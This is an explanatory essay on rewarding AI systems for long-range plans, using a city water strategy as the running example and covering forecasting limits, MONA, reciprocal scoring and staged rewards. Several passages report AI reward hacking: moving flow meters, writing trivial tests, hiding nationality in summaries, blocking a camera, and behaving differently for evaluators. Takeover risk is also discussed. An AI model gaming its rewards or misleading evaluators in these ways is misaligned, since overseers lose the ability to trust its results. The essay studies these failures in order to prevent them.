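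Some researchers think this kind of exploitation could cause far worse harm than bad advice. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human ratings, sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" as AI systems learn to game their grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He also said that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

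### What the selection model leaves out

The formula compares the winner with the average plan, which may be worse than doing nothing. If the average plan is one standard deviation worse than leaving the water system alone, the best of 100 plans chosen by a judge with a correlation of 0.2 is still half a standard deviation worse. Hu and Tang saw something like this when a model was used to improve instructions that were already good. The task was to classify questions by topic. With 16 test questions, the reported gain averaged 12.5 percentage points, but accuracy on unseen questions fell by 2.2 points. A council should therefore include "change nothing" among the options and correct its score in the same way.

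The bell curve is another simplification, since it implies that choosing from more plans always makes the winner better, if only slightly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with 800 prompts and 12,600 responses to each. As the number of responses grew, the true quality of the highest-scoring one rose and then fell in some cases, and fell from the start in others. This can happen if very large errors are more common than a bell curve allows, especially if the judge makes them mostly about bad plans. A developer who searches through millions of plans could then end up with a worse plan than one who looks at a hundred.

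In the model, the judge's errors about different plans are also unrelated. An error that raises every score equally doesn't change the ranking, but it makes the winner look better than it is. Hu and Tang found that shrinking scores in line with the model removed most of the average exaggeration but left errors of up to 8.5 points in individual settings, because all the candidates shared them. The judge also has much less to choose from when the plans are too similar, as with a hundred versions of the same reservoir instead of a hundred different ideas.

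Finally, the correction requires knowing r, which developers can only guess for the ten-year effects of new plans. The result is sensitive to this guess because the multiplier is r². A developer who assumes a correlation of 0.5 when it is really 0.2 will multiply the far scores by 0.25 instead of 0.04, giving them about six times too much weight.

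## Whether the forecasting record applies to plans made by AI

The evidence so far suggests a short argument against rewarding AI systems for the long-run effects that a judge expects their plans to have:

1. Much of a plan's worth depends on effects that arrive after the system has received its reward.
2. The judge therefore has to predict those effects in order to score the plan.
3. Predictions of distant effects carry little information.
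4. The reward therefore carries little information about the plan's long-run worth.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but how well they hold depends on the plan. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman distinguish work that people can evaluate on its own merits, such as software or the design of a bridge, from strategies that nobody can assess with confidence until someone carries them out. A bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers can test the design's stability before construction. The argument is therefore much stronger for a ten-year water strategy than for a computer program or a pump.

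The forecasting record may also be a poor guide to how well judges can predict the effects of plans. Tetlock's experts and the IMF's economists mostly forecast events they could not change. A planner can choose between courses of action and correct mistakes along the way, which makes some distant outcomes easier to predict.

### Comparing two plans

To rank two plans, a judge only needs to know which will turn out better, not how either will turn out. Suppose the judge forecasts how much water the city will have to spare in year ten under each plan, and typically misses by 20 million litres a day. If the errors in the two forecasts have a correlation of c, the typical error in the difference between them is

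20 × √(2(1 − c))

The table shows how often the judge would pick the better plan if the errors follow a bell curve.

| Correlation between errors | Typical error in the difference | Right when the better plan leads by 10 million litres | Right when it leads by 2 million litres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 million litres | 64% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 20 million litres | 69% | 54% |
| 0.9 | 9 million litres | 87% | 59% |

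A judge can compare two plans with less error than in forecasting one of them only if the forecast errors for the two plans have a correlation above 0.5. Two schedules for repairing the same pipes would probably have a correlation well above that. A reservoir and a desalination plant might not, because the reservoir depends on rain and the plant depends on the price of electricity.

Even when the errors are highly correlated, the judge does little better than guessing if the plans differ by only 2 million litres. Each such mistake does the city little harm, because the plans are almost equally good. These mistakes matter more in training, where thousands of them in favour of late benefits could teach a system to promise such benefits. The system's drafts may also become more alike as it improves. Both the differences between plans and the errors that don't cancel would then shrink, and ranking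 would get harder only if the differences shrank faster.

The argument is therefore considerably weaker when people compare plans that differ clearly and face the same risks. This helps explain how experts can rank policies better than chance, though most of the evidence that they can comes from effects that appeared fairly early.

### Steering instead of predicting

A planner who can act on new information may not need to predict it. Suppose the gap between the city's water supply and its target drifts at random, typically by 10 million litres a day each year. If σ² is the variance of one year's shock and nobody acts, the variance of the gap after h years is

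h × σ²

Now suppose a manager measures the gap every year and closes a fraction k of it. The variance becomes

σ² × (1 − (1 − k)^(2h)) ÷ (1 − (1 − k)²)

The first formula grows without limit, while the second levels off at σ² ÷ (1 − (1 − k)²) because old shocks keep shrinking as new ones arrive. The table gives the typical size of the gap in millions of litres a day.

| Response | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 25 years |
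|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 10 | 32 | 50 |
| A manager closes 20% of the gap each year | 10 | 17 | 17 |
| A manager closes half of the gap each year | 10 | 12 | 12 |

The manager can react to droughts and waves of migration without foreseeing them. These reactions turn a random walk into a series that returns to a target, so a judge can forecast year 25 as accurately as year ten. Inflation may be a real example, since central banks change interest rates to keep it near a target. Where they succeed, the target is a good long-range forecast.

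Steering is less effective when corrections are slow. If a correction takes L years to work, even a perfect one leaves the gap with a variance of L × σ², because shocks keep arriving until then. Higher prices that reduced demand within a year could hold the typical gap to 10 million litres. A reservoir that took eight years to build would leave a typical gap of 28 million, hardly better than doing nothing for ten years. The planner therefore needs to forecast only as far ahead as the corrections take to work, which may be much less than the length of the plan. But some damage, such as salt water entering the aquifer, may be impossible to correct.

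When steering works, the outcome depends mostly on the planner's aim. Suppose two AI systems would each manage the city's water by closing half of any gap between supply and their target every year. One aims to meet the city's needs, while the other aims to save money and lets supply settle 40 million litres a day below those needs. In year ten, supply will typically be within about 12 million litres a day of the system's target. A judge who forecasts supply without knowing which system wrote the plan will typically be off by 23 million litres a day, and three-quarters of the variance in that error comes from not knowing the aim.

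This makes the judge's task circular, because the developer wanted to use the scores to train a system with the right aim, but the judge has to know the system's aim to predict what its plan will do. Good scores may not reveal that aim. In the discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay on the website LessWrong, one commenter argued that systems with many different long-term goals would all perform well in training, because a system that performed badly would have its goals changed. Another commenter called this speculative but plausible.

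Steering is thus a stronger objection to the argument than comparison, but only if the judge has another reason to trust the planner's aim. If the aim is wrong, a skilled planner is worse than an unskilled one, because it will correct accidents that might have led to a better result.

### Whether AI planners can see further than their judges

An AI system might foresee a plan's effects in year ten much better than the plan's judge can. If so, the judge could reject excellent plans without ever learning why they were good. Barak and Edelman doubt that AI systems will have this kind of advantage. They wrote their essay in response to the fear that AI systems will take control from people through strategies too complex for people to understand.

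One argument is that better information processing brings diminishing returns at longer horizons. On this account, forecasting errors grow until they match those of a simple rule, such as using the historical average. Beyond that point, even a very sophisticated forecaster can't beat the rule. Growth and weather forecasts show a similar pattern.

Barak and Edelman illustrate the argument by comparing a company whose human chief executive uses AI engineers and advisers with a company run by an AI system. An AI adviser can explain how a decision, such as selling a product at a loss, would improve something people can measure, such as market share. An AI chief executive could follow a strategy with no short explanation, much as a chess computer may sacrifice its queen because of an enormous tree of possible moves and replies. The company would have to trust this strategy for years before seeing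 the benefits. Barak and Edelman think such strategies are far less useful outside games because unpredictable events disrupt them. They conclude that "an AI engineer will be much more useful than an AI CEO."

They also expect long-range planning to be hard to learn through reinforcement learning. If a system is rewarded only at the end of a long series of steps, any of which can lead to a dead end, the chance of a useful reward falls exponentially with the number of steps. With a 5% chance of a dead end at each step, 60% of attempts would survive ten steps, but only 0.6% would survive 100. A chess program can find the attempts that work by replaying a position millions of times, but a city that has built a reservoir can't return to year one and try another.

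Barak and Edelman's evidence from people is weaker. In Swedish army entrance tests, men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors had scored about 1.2 above. Barak and Edelman take this as a sign that long-range decisions depend less on the kind of ability AI systems would excel at. But companies also choose leaders for other qualities, which would lower the leaders' average score even if intelligence helped them considerably. One LessWrong reply pointed out that the scores also can't show what ability far beyond the human range would achieve.

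Other readers questioned whether AI systems would be safe even if the argument were correct. One noted that an AI system needs to find only one kind of long-range strategy that works. Another suggested that a system with no advantage in long-range planning would use short plans in areas where it did have an advantage, such as breaking into computer networks.

Vanessa Kosoy objected that Barak and Edelman had misapplied chaos theory. She argued that a chaotic system loses all trace of its starting point if it stays within a limited range of states, but wealth and technology have no upper limit that matters here and have kept growing for a long time without settling into a stable pattern. One of the two replied that this growth is the predictable part of the future, that a fairly simple rule is the best way to forecast it, and that the rest is noise over the long run.

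A simple calculation suggests that both sides are partly right. Suppose one plan adds 2 million litres a day more than another to the city's supply every year, and random shocks typically change the difference between them by 10 million a year. After h years, the better plan's expected lead is 2h million litres a day, and the typical combined effect of the shocks is 10√h million. The chance that the better plan is ahead rises from 58% after one year to 74% after ten and 84% after 25. Its advantage therefore becomes clearer over longer horizons, as Kosoy's objection would suggest. But the judge can simply choose the plan that adds water faster. It is hard to know which one that is, because any error in the estimated rates causes an error in the forecast lead that grows as quickly as the lead itself.

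### What chaos rules out

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, make a more general argument about an AI system with unlimited thinking ability that still has to obey the laws of physics. In 1814, the mathematician Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the position of everything in nature and could therefore calculate the whole future. Heninger and Johnson reply that no real intelligence could measure the present precisely enough to predict the future of a chaotic system in this way.

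When errors grow exponentially, each tenfold gain in measurement precision extends a forecast by only the same amount of time. According to Heninger and Johnson, the most precise measurement ever made, of the electron's magnetism, has nine significant digits. If someone could measure the whole atmosphere that precisely and errors doubled every two days, the forecast would still fail after about 60 days, and much sooner if the two-week limit holds.

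Heninger and Johnson accept that forecasters can often predict a chaotic system's averages and typical variation, and that an AI system might find patterns people have missed. In some systems, however, even the averages and typical variation change unpredictably. They also acknowledge that limits on prediction are harder to prove for the messy systems people care about most. For instance, individual neurons can behave chaotically, but nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic.

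Some readers replied that a limit on prediction doesn't necessarily limit action. People cope with the weather partly by preparing for a range of conditions, and a good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it. An AI system could write plans that don't depend on unpredictable events. For example, a city's water plan might combine several sources so that there would be enough water whether the decade was wet or dry.

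An AI that can't predict everything could still predict far more than people do. In the 25-year study of nuclear proliferation, experts had much smaller errors than well-educated generalists, so the generalists had not reached the limit of what could be predicted. We can't determine from chaos theory how close the experts were to that limit. So far, tests have not clearly shown that AI systems are better than people at long-range forecasting, and in some tests stronger models did worse at the longest horizons.

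If AI planners face the same forecasting limits as their judges, the reward still carries little information about year ten, but less is lost because the judge isn't overlooking any planner with better foresight. A system can still exploit the judge's errors, since that only requires learning what the judge likes today.

### Inspecting how a plan works

A judge can often tell that a plan is bad without forecasting anything. If a reservoir plan relies on a river that another city already has the right to use, it will fail whatever happens to rainfall or migration. Suppose 60 of 100 plans contain a fatal flaw of this kind and the other 40 are sound. If the judge catches 80% of the flawed plans and rejects no sound ones, 52 plans remain, and the share that are sound rises from 40% to 77%.

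Barak and Edelman are optimistic about such checks because understanding an idea is usually easier than discovering it. They point out that quantum mechanics took thousands of years and several scientific revolutions to discover, yet undergraduates now learn it. Similarly, an AI system might need great effort to find a plan but be able to explain it to a much less capable judge.

Some good plans can't pass this kind of test in advance. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay gave the example of Richard Hamilton, a mathematician who outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes. His approach wasn't obviously useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. A judge who demanded a convincing case for every step at the start might have rejected it. If Barak and Edelman are right that strategies without short explanations seldom succeed in the real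 world, a city would lose little by rejecting such strategies, but a research institute might lose more.

Inspection also works better for some parts of a plan than for others. An engineer who understands why a new pipe carries water today has good reason to expect it to work in year ten, but an economist who understands how households respond to this year's prices can be less confident about later years, because habits and incomes change. Early signs can help when a plan specifies them. If repairs were supposed to cut leaks by a fifth within a year and didn't, the council can see that something is wrong without a ten-year forecast. If leaks do fall, someone still has to predict whether they will stay low.

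Inspection therefore weakens the claim that a judge must predict a plan's distant effects to score it. It is most useful for rejecting flawed plans and much less useful for choosing the best of several sound ones. It also becomes less reliable if the developer rewards the AI for explanations that convince the judge. Barak and Edelman acknowledge that a system can learn to exploit a set of tests, though they think developers can probably prevent this with standard techniques. Prevention may be harder than they expected, judging by the chatbot that learned to get high grades by inventing a policy.

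### Weak foresight and large stakes

Even a very weak forecast may deserve attention if the stakes are large enough. Tarsney examines an extreme case in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions affect the far future, which Tarsney takes to begin 1,000 years from now. The challenge is that people may predict these effects so poorly that they should base their decisions on nearer effects, despite the enormous size of the future.

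Tarsney separates this problem from a lack of power. He finds it implausible that nothing anyone can do now will make a lasting difference. Someone who knew the true odds of every outcome could write a book of instructions for improving the future, and include enough new theorems and accurate predictions to persuade powerful people to follow it. If we can't improve the far future, he argues, it is because we don't know which actions would improve it.

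His models don't require a detailed forecast of the future. They ask how long a difference made now would last. For example, preventing humanity's extinction makes no further difference once a later catastrophe destroys civilisation anyway. It also stops mattering if another civilisation would have arisen to replace ours. If such events happen at a rate of r per year, the chance that the difference lasts t years is e^(−rt). When an action raises the chance of a good state by p, and that state is worth v per year, the total expected value is approximately

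p × v ÷ r

The same formula applies to smaller plans. Suppose a desalination plant would benefit a city every year until a later council closed it, or until the city would have built one anyway. The expected benefit is 20 years of water if the combined rate of these events is 5% a year, but only five years if the rate is 20%.

Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Spending it on reducing the risk of human extinction might raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by one in 50 trillion, a figure he considers very pessimistic. If humanity stays on Earth and produces 6 billion healthy years of life annually, that increase is worth about an hour of healthy life per year. The benefit would take around 83 million years to match that of the health programmes, so r would have to be below 0.000000012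 a year.

The result is very different if humanity settles other stars, because the number of stars within reach then grows with the cube of time. Spending to reduce extinction risk is then the better choice if r is below 0.000135, or about one event every 7,400 years. In parts of this model, making such events ten times rarer makes the spending 10,000 times more valuable. But however small r is, the chance that the difference survives eventually falls faster than the number of stars grows.

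Nobody knows r or whether humanity will settle other stars, so Tarsney also calculates the effect of this uncertainty. He assigns a one-in-a-thousand chance to settlement and, if it happens, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is at most 0.000001. The spending on extinction risk is then worth at least 47 times as much as the health programmes, but almost all of that value comes from the one-in-a-million chance that both are true. On some plausible assumptions, the spending is better only because of possibilities with a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Tarsney concludes that poor foresight is a serious problem for longtermism but not a fatal one, unless we should refuse to let such tiny probabilities decide what we do.

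This is a good objection to ignoring distant effects just because forecasts of them are weak. But it doesn't make the forecasts more informative, and it could make them more dangerous as rewards. If a judge multiplies small probabilities by enormous benefits, a system can raise its score by describing a larger benefit, and no one will be able to check the claim within the system's lifetime. The probabilities are also poorly known. The estimates Tarsney lists for how much $1 million could change the risk of extinction differ by a factor of up to five million.

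Large stakes also help only if the judge can tell whether a plan is more likely to do good or harm. Tarsney assumes that the spending makes survival more likely. If the spending made survival less likely by the same amount, the expected harm would equal the expected benefit he calculates.

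## Ways to reward plans whose effects come later

A developer who wants an AI system to plan ten years ahead must choose what to base the reward on. The table compares five options by how much long-range prediction each requires from the judge.

| Method | What the judge must predict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each step | How the step will affect the rest of the plan | Good steps earn nothing if the judge can't see their value |
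| Pay judges for matching other judges | The same, with more reason to try hard | Judges can share an error |
| Show the judge simulated results | Little, because a simulator does the predicting | The simulator may be wrong |
| Wait for real results | Nothing | Each lesson takes ten years |
| Reward measurable stages | Whether early results will last | Early results can mislead |

### Approving one step at a time

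Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it. Suppose an AI system runs a city's water network and earns a reward every quarter for low measured leakage. If it moves the flow meters away from the worst pipes in the first quarter, all its later rewards will be higher. Training will make that choice more likely, even if nobody understands why the rewards rose.

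Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed cutting this link. Their method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each action only on

immediate reward + the judge's approval

The approval is the judge's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Rewards that arrive later don't count towards earlier actions, so the system is rewarded for moving the meters only if the judge likes the idea at the time. The system can still learn long plans, as long as each step looks useful to the judge.

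The researchers tested MONA in small environments designed so that a system could gain reward by cheating over several steps. In one, a language model wrote tests for a computer program, then wrote the program and was rewarded if it passed those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. The model trained with MONA earned a lower reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

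In another environment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. After ordinary training, the model encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the applicant's nationality did not affect the decisions.

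The last environment was a grid game in which a system had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed from the published data that, after ordinary training, the system blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases. With MONA, it never did this, and it completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

These results show that MONA can remove a particular incentive. But a ten-year plan written in one go is a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a step, so it can't stop the system from filling the plan with promises the judge overrates. David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, told Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, that the usual training on people's ratings of single responses is already a kind of MONA. The method would therefore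 help the city much more if the AI system also carried out the plan, one decision at a time.

### The judge's foresight as a limit on performance

Under MONA, any foresight beyond the immediate reward has to come from the judge. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if the judge's approval equals the true expected result of continuing in the best possible way, the trained system will be optimal. If the approval equals the true expected result of an expert taking over after each step, the system will do at least as well as the expert. A judge of ten-year plans can only estimate these results, so neither guarantee applies.

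We can roughly estimate the loss with the earlier model of choosing among plans. If the judge's errors are random, choosing the action with the highest approval captures only a share r of the gain from perfect foresight, where r is the correlation between approval and true effects. If r fell by 15% with each year of horizon, the system would capture 72% of the possible gain from effects two years away, 20% from effects ten years away and 2% from effects 25 years away. A more capable system might propose better actions, but choosing among them by approval would still capture only this share of the possible gain.

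Farquhar and colleagues accept that this could reduce performance. Their example is the 37th move in a 2016 game of Go between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. The move baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant, and a system trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the example was a weaker objection than it looks. Commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, and people can often understand a surprising opening by looking about ten moves ahead in a game of 200. A judge with a short horizon can therefore approve some very good long-range choices whose advantages start to show early.

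In the grid game, the researchers simulated poor foresight by adding noise to the approval. The system then had to learn from real rewards over more steps to perform well, but they could still find a setting that worked without cheating. Heath replaced the ideal approval with approval learned from examples, which is closer to what a developer would have. The best version never cheated but completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the low figure may be due more to short training than to weak approval.

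Better forecasts can even make approval less safe. Filan pointed out that a judge who predicts a high score without understanding how the plan achieves it will approve of cheating. In the city, such a judge might correctly predict that reorganising the meters will lower reported leakage, and reward the idea. A judge who didn't foresee the drop would see no reason to approve, and one who understood its cause would object. Lindner agreed that this could happen if the approval came from a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes, but found it hard to imagine a person predicting the result that well without noticing the cheating.

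### Paying judges before anyone knows the answer

If approval is only as good as the judge's forecasts, the developer may want to pay judges for accuracy, which normally means waiting for the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts instead. People with strong records are divided into two separate teams, and each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. Someone who expects the other team to work hard and report honestly should do the same, because the truth is the most obvious answer for both teams to converge on.

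Rewarding forecasters for matching each other can have more than one stable outcome. In the researchers' example, three people forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. Each outcome is stable because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that at least one person always does the careful work, and that careful workers will reach the same answer, only the last outcome is stable.

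Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, less than a month ahead. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The first competed for prizes based on the real outcomes, the second competed for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters, and the third had the same chance of a prize whatever they forecast. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations relative to the third group's average, so lower is better.

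| Basis for the prize | Central estimate | Whole range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Real outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Chance | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Predicting the panel therefore worked almost as well as predicting reality, at least on questions where the panel was accurate. The superforecasters' median on the central estimate was −0.87. Nobody has shown that a panel would substitute as well for the truth about year ten.

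A second study came closer to judging plans. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters predicted US deaths from COVID-19 with and without 13 policies, such as a mask mandate. The teams did not communicate, yet their rankings of the policies by predicted lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and almost 379,000 people died. They predicted about 110,000 deaths for 2021, and nearly 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September.

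The ranking could still be right, because an error about the whole epidemic affects the forecasts for every policy. Later research supported the forecasters' prediction that banning gatherings of more than 50 people would achieve little. They had ranked a stay-at-home order as the best single policy, but the research found only weak evidence for such orders. However, the order they considered was stricter than most real ones.

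The teams' agreement is therefore poor evidence of accuracy. Suppose all judges of a water plan share an error of 20 million litres a day, perhaps from using the same population forecast, and each adds an independent error of 5 million. The averages of two teams of 12 would typically differ by only 2 million litres, but both would miss by about 20 million. Reciprocal scoring rewards judges for keeping the shared error, since anyone who corrects it alone moves away from the other team's estimate.

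The same problem discourages forecasters from using knowledge that few others have. Karger and colleagues respond that large teams will usually find the same information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding it, the whole team will miss it 0.5% of the time. But if each has a 1% chance, the team will miss it 61% of the time. In that case, an engineer who knows about an unmapped fault under the reservoir would earn more by ignoring it in her forecast.

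AI judges may share errors too, but some evidence suggests that a related method can recognise good answers from AI systems. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) used peer prediction, which scores answers by comparing them with other answers instead of the truth, and found that larger language models received higher scores across 85 subjects where researchers could check the answers. For long-range risks, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock allow in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the gains from reciprocal scoring may be modest and limited to one to five years.

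### Showing the judge simulated results

A developer can show judges a simulated future instead of asking them to imagine one. Liang and colleagues trained a chatbot on ratings that simulated shoppers gave only after learning how their purchase turned out, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In a test with 200 people, they scored buying an unsuitable product as −1, buying nothing as 0 and buying the cheapest suitable product as 1. People advised by this chatbot averaged 0.43, compared with −0.16 for people advised by a chatbot trained on immediate ratings.

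Even an inaccurate simulator removes the incentive to deceive, though its errors add mistakes to the training. The chatbot's sales talk isn't an input to the simulator, so a false claim about a television can't improve the simulated television.

Accuracy matters much more for ranking water plans. Suppose a simulator is perfectly calibrated but has no more information than a judge whose forecasts correlate at 0.2 with the true effects. Each run also includes random events, so a single run's result correlates at only 0.2², or 0.04, with the true effect. Averaging 100 runs of each plan raises this to 0.18, and no number of runs can raise it above 0.2. Testing all the plans against the same simulated droughts would remove some of the noise but add no information about the future.

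A water plan also differs from sales talk because the simulator takes it as input, so the AI system can learn to exploit the simulator's errors as it would a judge's. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar weakness in the loan task when they based approval on the outcome after a frozen model finished the job. The system quickly went back to hiding signals of nationality in its summaries, because those signals improved the frozen model's decisions.

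*MONA three month later* argues against basing approval on highly accurate predictions of outcomes. It says the judge should approve only paths that a trusted person can imagine and understand. For future systems much more capable than people, it recommends foresight over hindsight, with other methods to prevent deception within a step. Hindsight is useful when a system can mislead the judge about facts it can't change, such as a product's features, but it is riskier when the system can influence the result the judge will see.

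An AI judge may also use a simulator badly or not at all. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that AI agents with access to a simulator often chose not to use it. When they did use it, they sometimes misread the results or kept replanning without making progress.

### Waiting for real results

Only real outcomes free the judge from prediction altogether. Besides the ten-year delay, the main cost is the number of plans that cities would have to carry out. Suppose cities' water supplies in year ten vary by 20 million litres a day for reasons unrelated to their plans. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two types of plan at the usual 5% significance level, the number of cities needed for each type is about

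15.7 × (20 ÷ difference)²

This gives 63 cities for each type if one type is better by 10 million litres a day, and about 1,570 if it is better by 2 million. Training can use weaker evidence than a significance test requires, but it has to compare far more than two types of plan.

Even selecting a good judge by comparing forecasts with real outcomes is slow. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes around 100 questions to distinguish consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones, and participants in the Good Judgment Project needed nine months to build such a record. If every question concerned a ten-year plan, a developer would need about 100 plans and would have to wait a decade for their outcomes.

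Replaying past events avoids some of the wait for a plan's results. In *ReLiveGym* (2026), AI agents act while several weeks of recorded events are replayed. After each simulated day, the agent receives a summary of its past commitments and how they turned out. A developer could also replay 50 years of rainfall to see how often a proposed reservoir would have run dry. But the records can't show how residents would have responded to a price rise that never happened, so replay is better for testing plans against past conditions than for measuring their effects on people.

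Rewarding a system for real outcomes can also reward cheating. A system rewarded in year ten has ten years to influence the measurements, which is the problem MONA was designed to prevent. The city would need meters that the system can't control.

### Rewarding measurable stages

A compromise is to divide the plan into stages and reward each stage when its results arrive. The city could measure leakage after one year, the response to higher prices after two years, and the state of the aquifer throughout. If it rewarded the system every two years, it could run five rounds of training in a decade instead of one.

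How well this works depends on the correlation between early and final results. If that correlation is 0.5, choosing the plan with the best measured year-two results out of 100 gives an expected true value 1.25 standard deviations above average. A judge whose ten-year forecasts have a correlation of 0.2 with the final results would get only 0.5. Forecasting the year-two results instead of measuring them would help less. If those forecasts had a correlation of 0.8 with the actual year-two results and held no other information about year ten, their correlation with the final results would be 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A judge who understood how year-two results relate to final ones could have made an equally good ten-year forecast directly, so checkpoints add new information only when someone measures them.

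Good early results can also predict worse final ones. Pumping more from the aquifer increases the supply in year two but may leave less in year ten. If the correlation between early and final results is −0.3, the plan with the best early results will on average end up 0.75 standard deviations worse than the average plan. Looking slightly further ahead doesn't always help. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a simple problem in which a system that considers one step earns 91 points, while a system that considers two earns −91.

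Dropping weak plans early has a similar risk. *ReLiveGym* started three agents at once and removed the worse performers on days 2 and 7 to save money. This is sensible if good agents do well from the start, but it would eliminate an agent whose choices produced good results only in the third week.

The best checkpoints are therefore quantities that change slowly and matter in themselves. If the aquifer's level correlates at 0.95 from one year to the next, its levels in years two and ten correlate at 0.66. For river flow, with a yearly correlation of 0.4, the correlation over the same eight years is below 0.001. Rewarding the aquifer's level as well as the supply would also make overpumping less attractive.

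Developers already use intermediate rewards for long computer tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) surveys such methods, including models that score an agent's progress at each step. These rewards can speed up learning, but *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each added reward gives the system something new to exploit. A system rewarded for kilometres of water pipe repaired might choose the easiest pipes instead of the leakiest.

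*OpenReward* (2025) reduced this problem when training AI judges to look up evidence, by rewarding searches only when the final judgement was correct. The judges searched too much when searches were rewarded regardless of the final judgement, and too little when only the final judgement was rewarded. The city could copy the rule by rewarding checkpoints only if the whole plan succeeded, but then it would be back to waiting ten years.

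A more practical option is to combine measured results with a judge's approval. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version of MONA that uses real rewards for a fixed number of steps and the judge's approval for everything after that. The city could reward two years of measured results, plus the judge's discounted score for the position the system had reached by then. The judge would have to predict eight years ahead instead of ten, and would know how households had responded to the first price rise. In the grid game, counting real rewards over more steps tended to improve performance but also made cheating more common. The length of each stage should therefore depend partly on how well the city can protect its measurements.

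This combination would help less with the reservoir. If construction takes eight years, checkpoints during that time can show whether the work is on schedule and within budget, but not whether the city will need the water.
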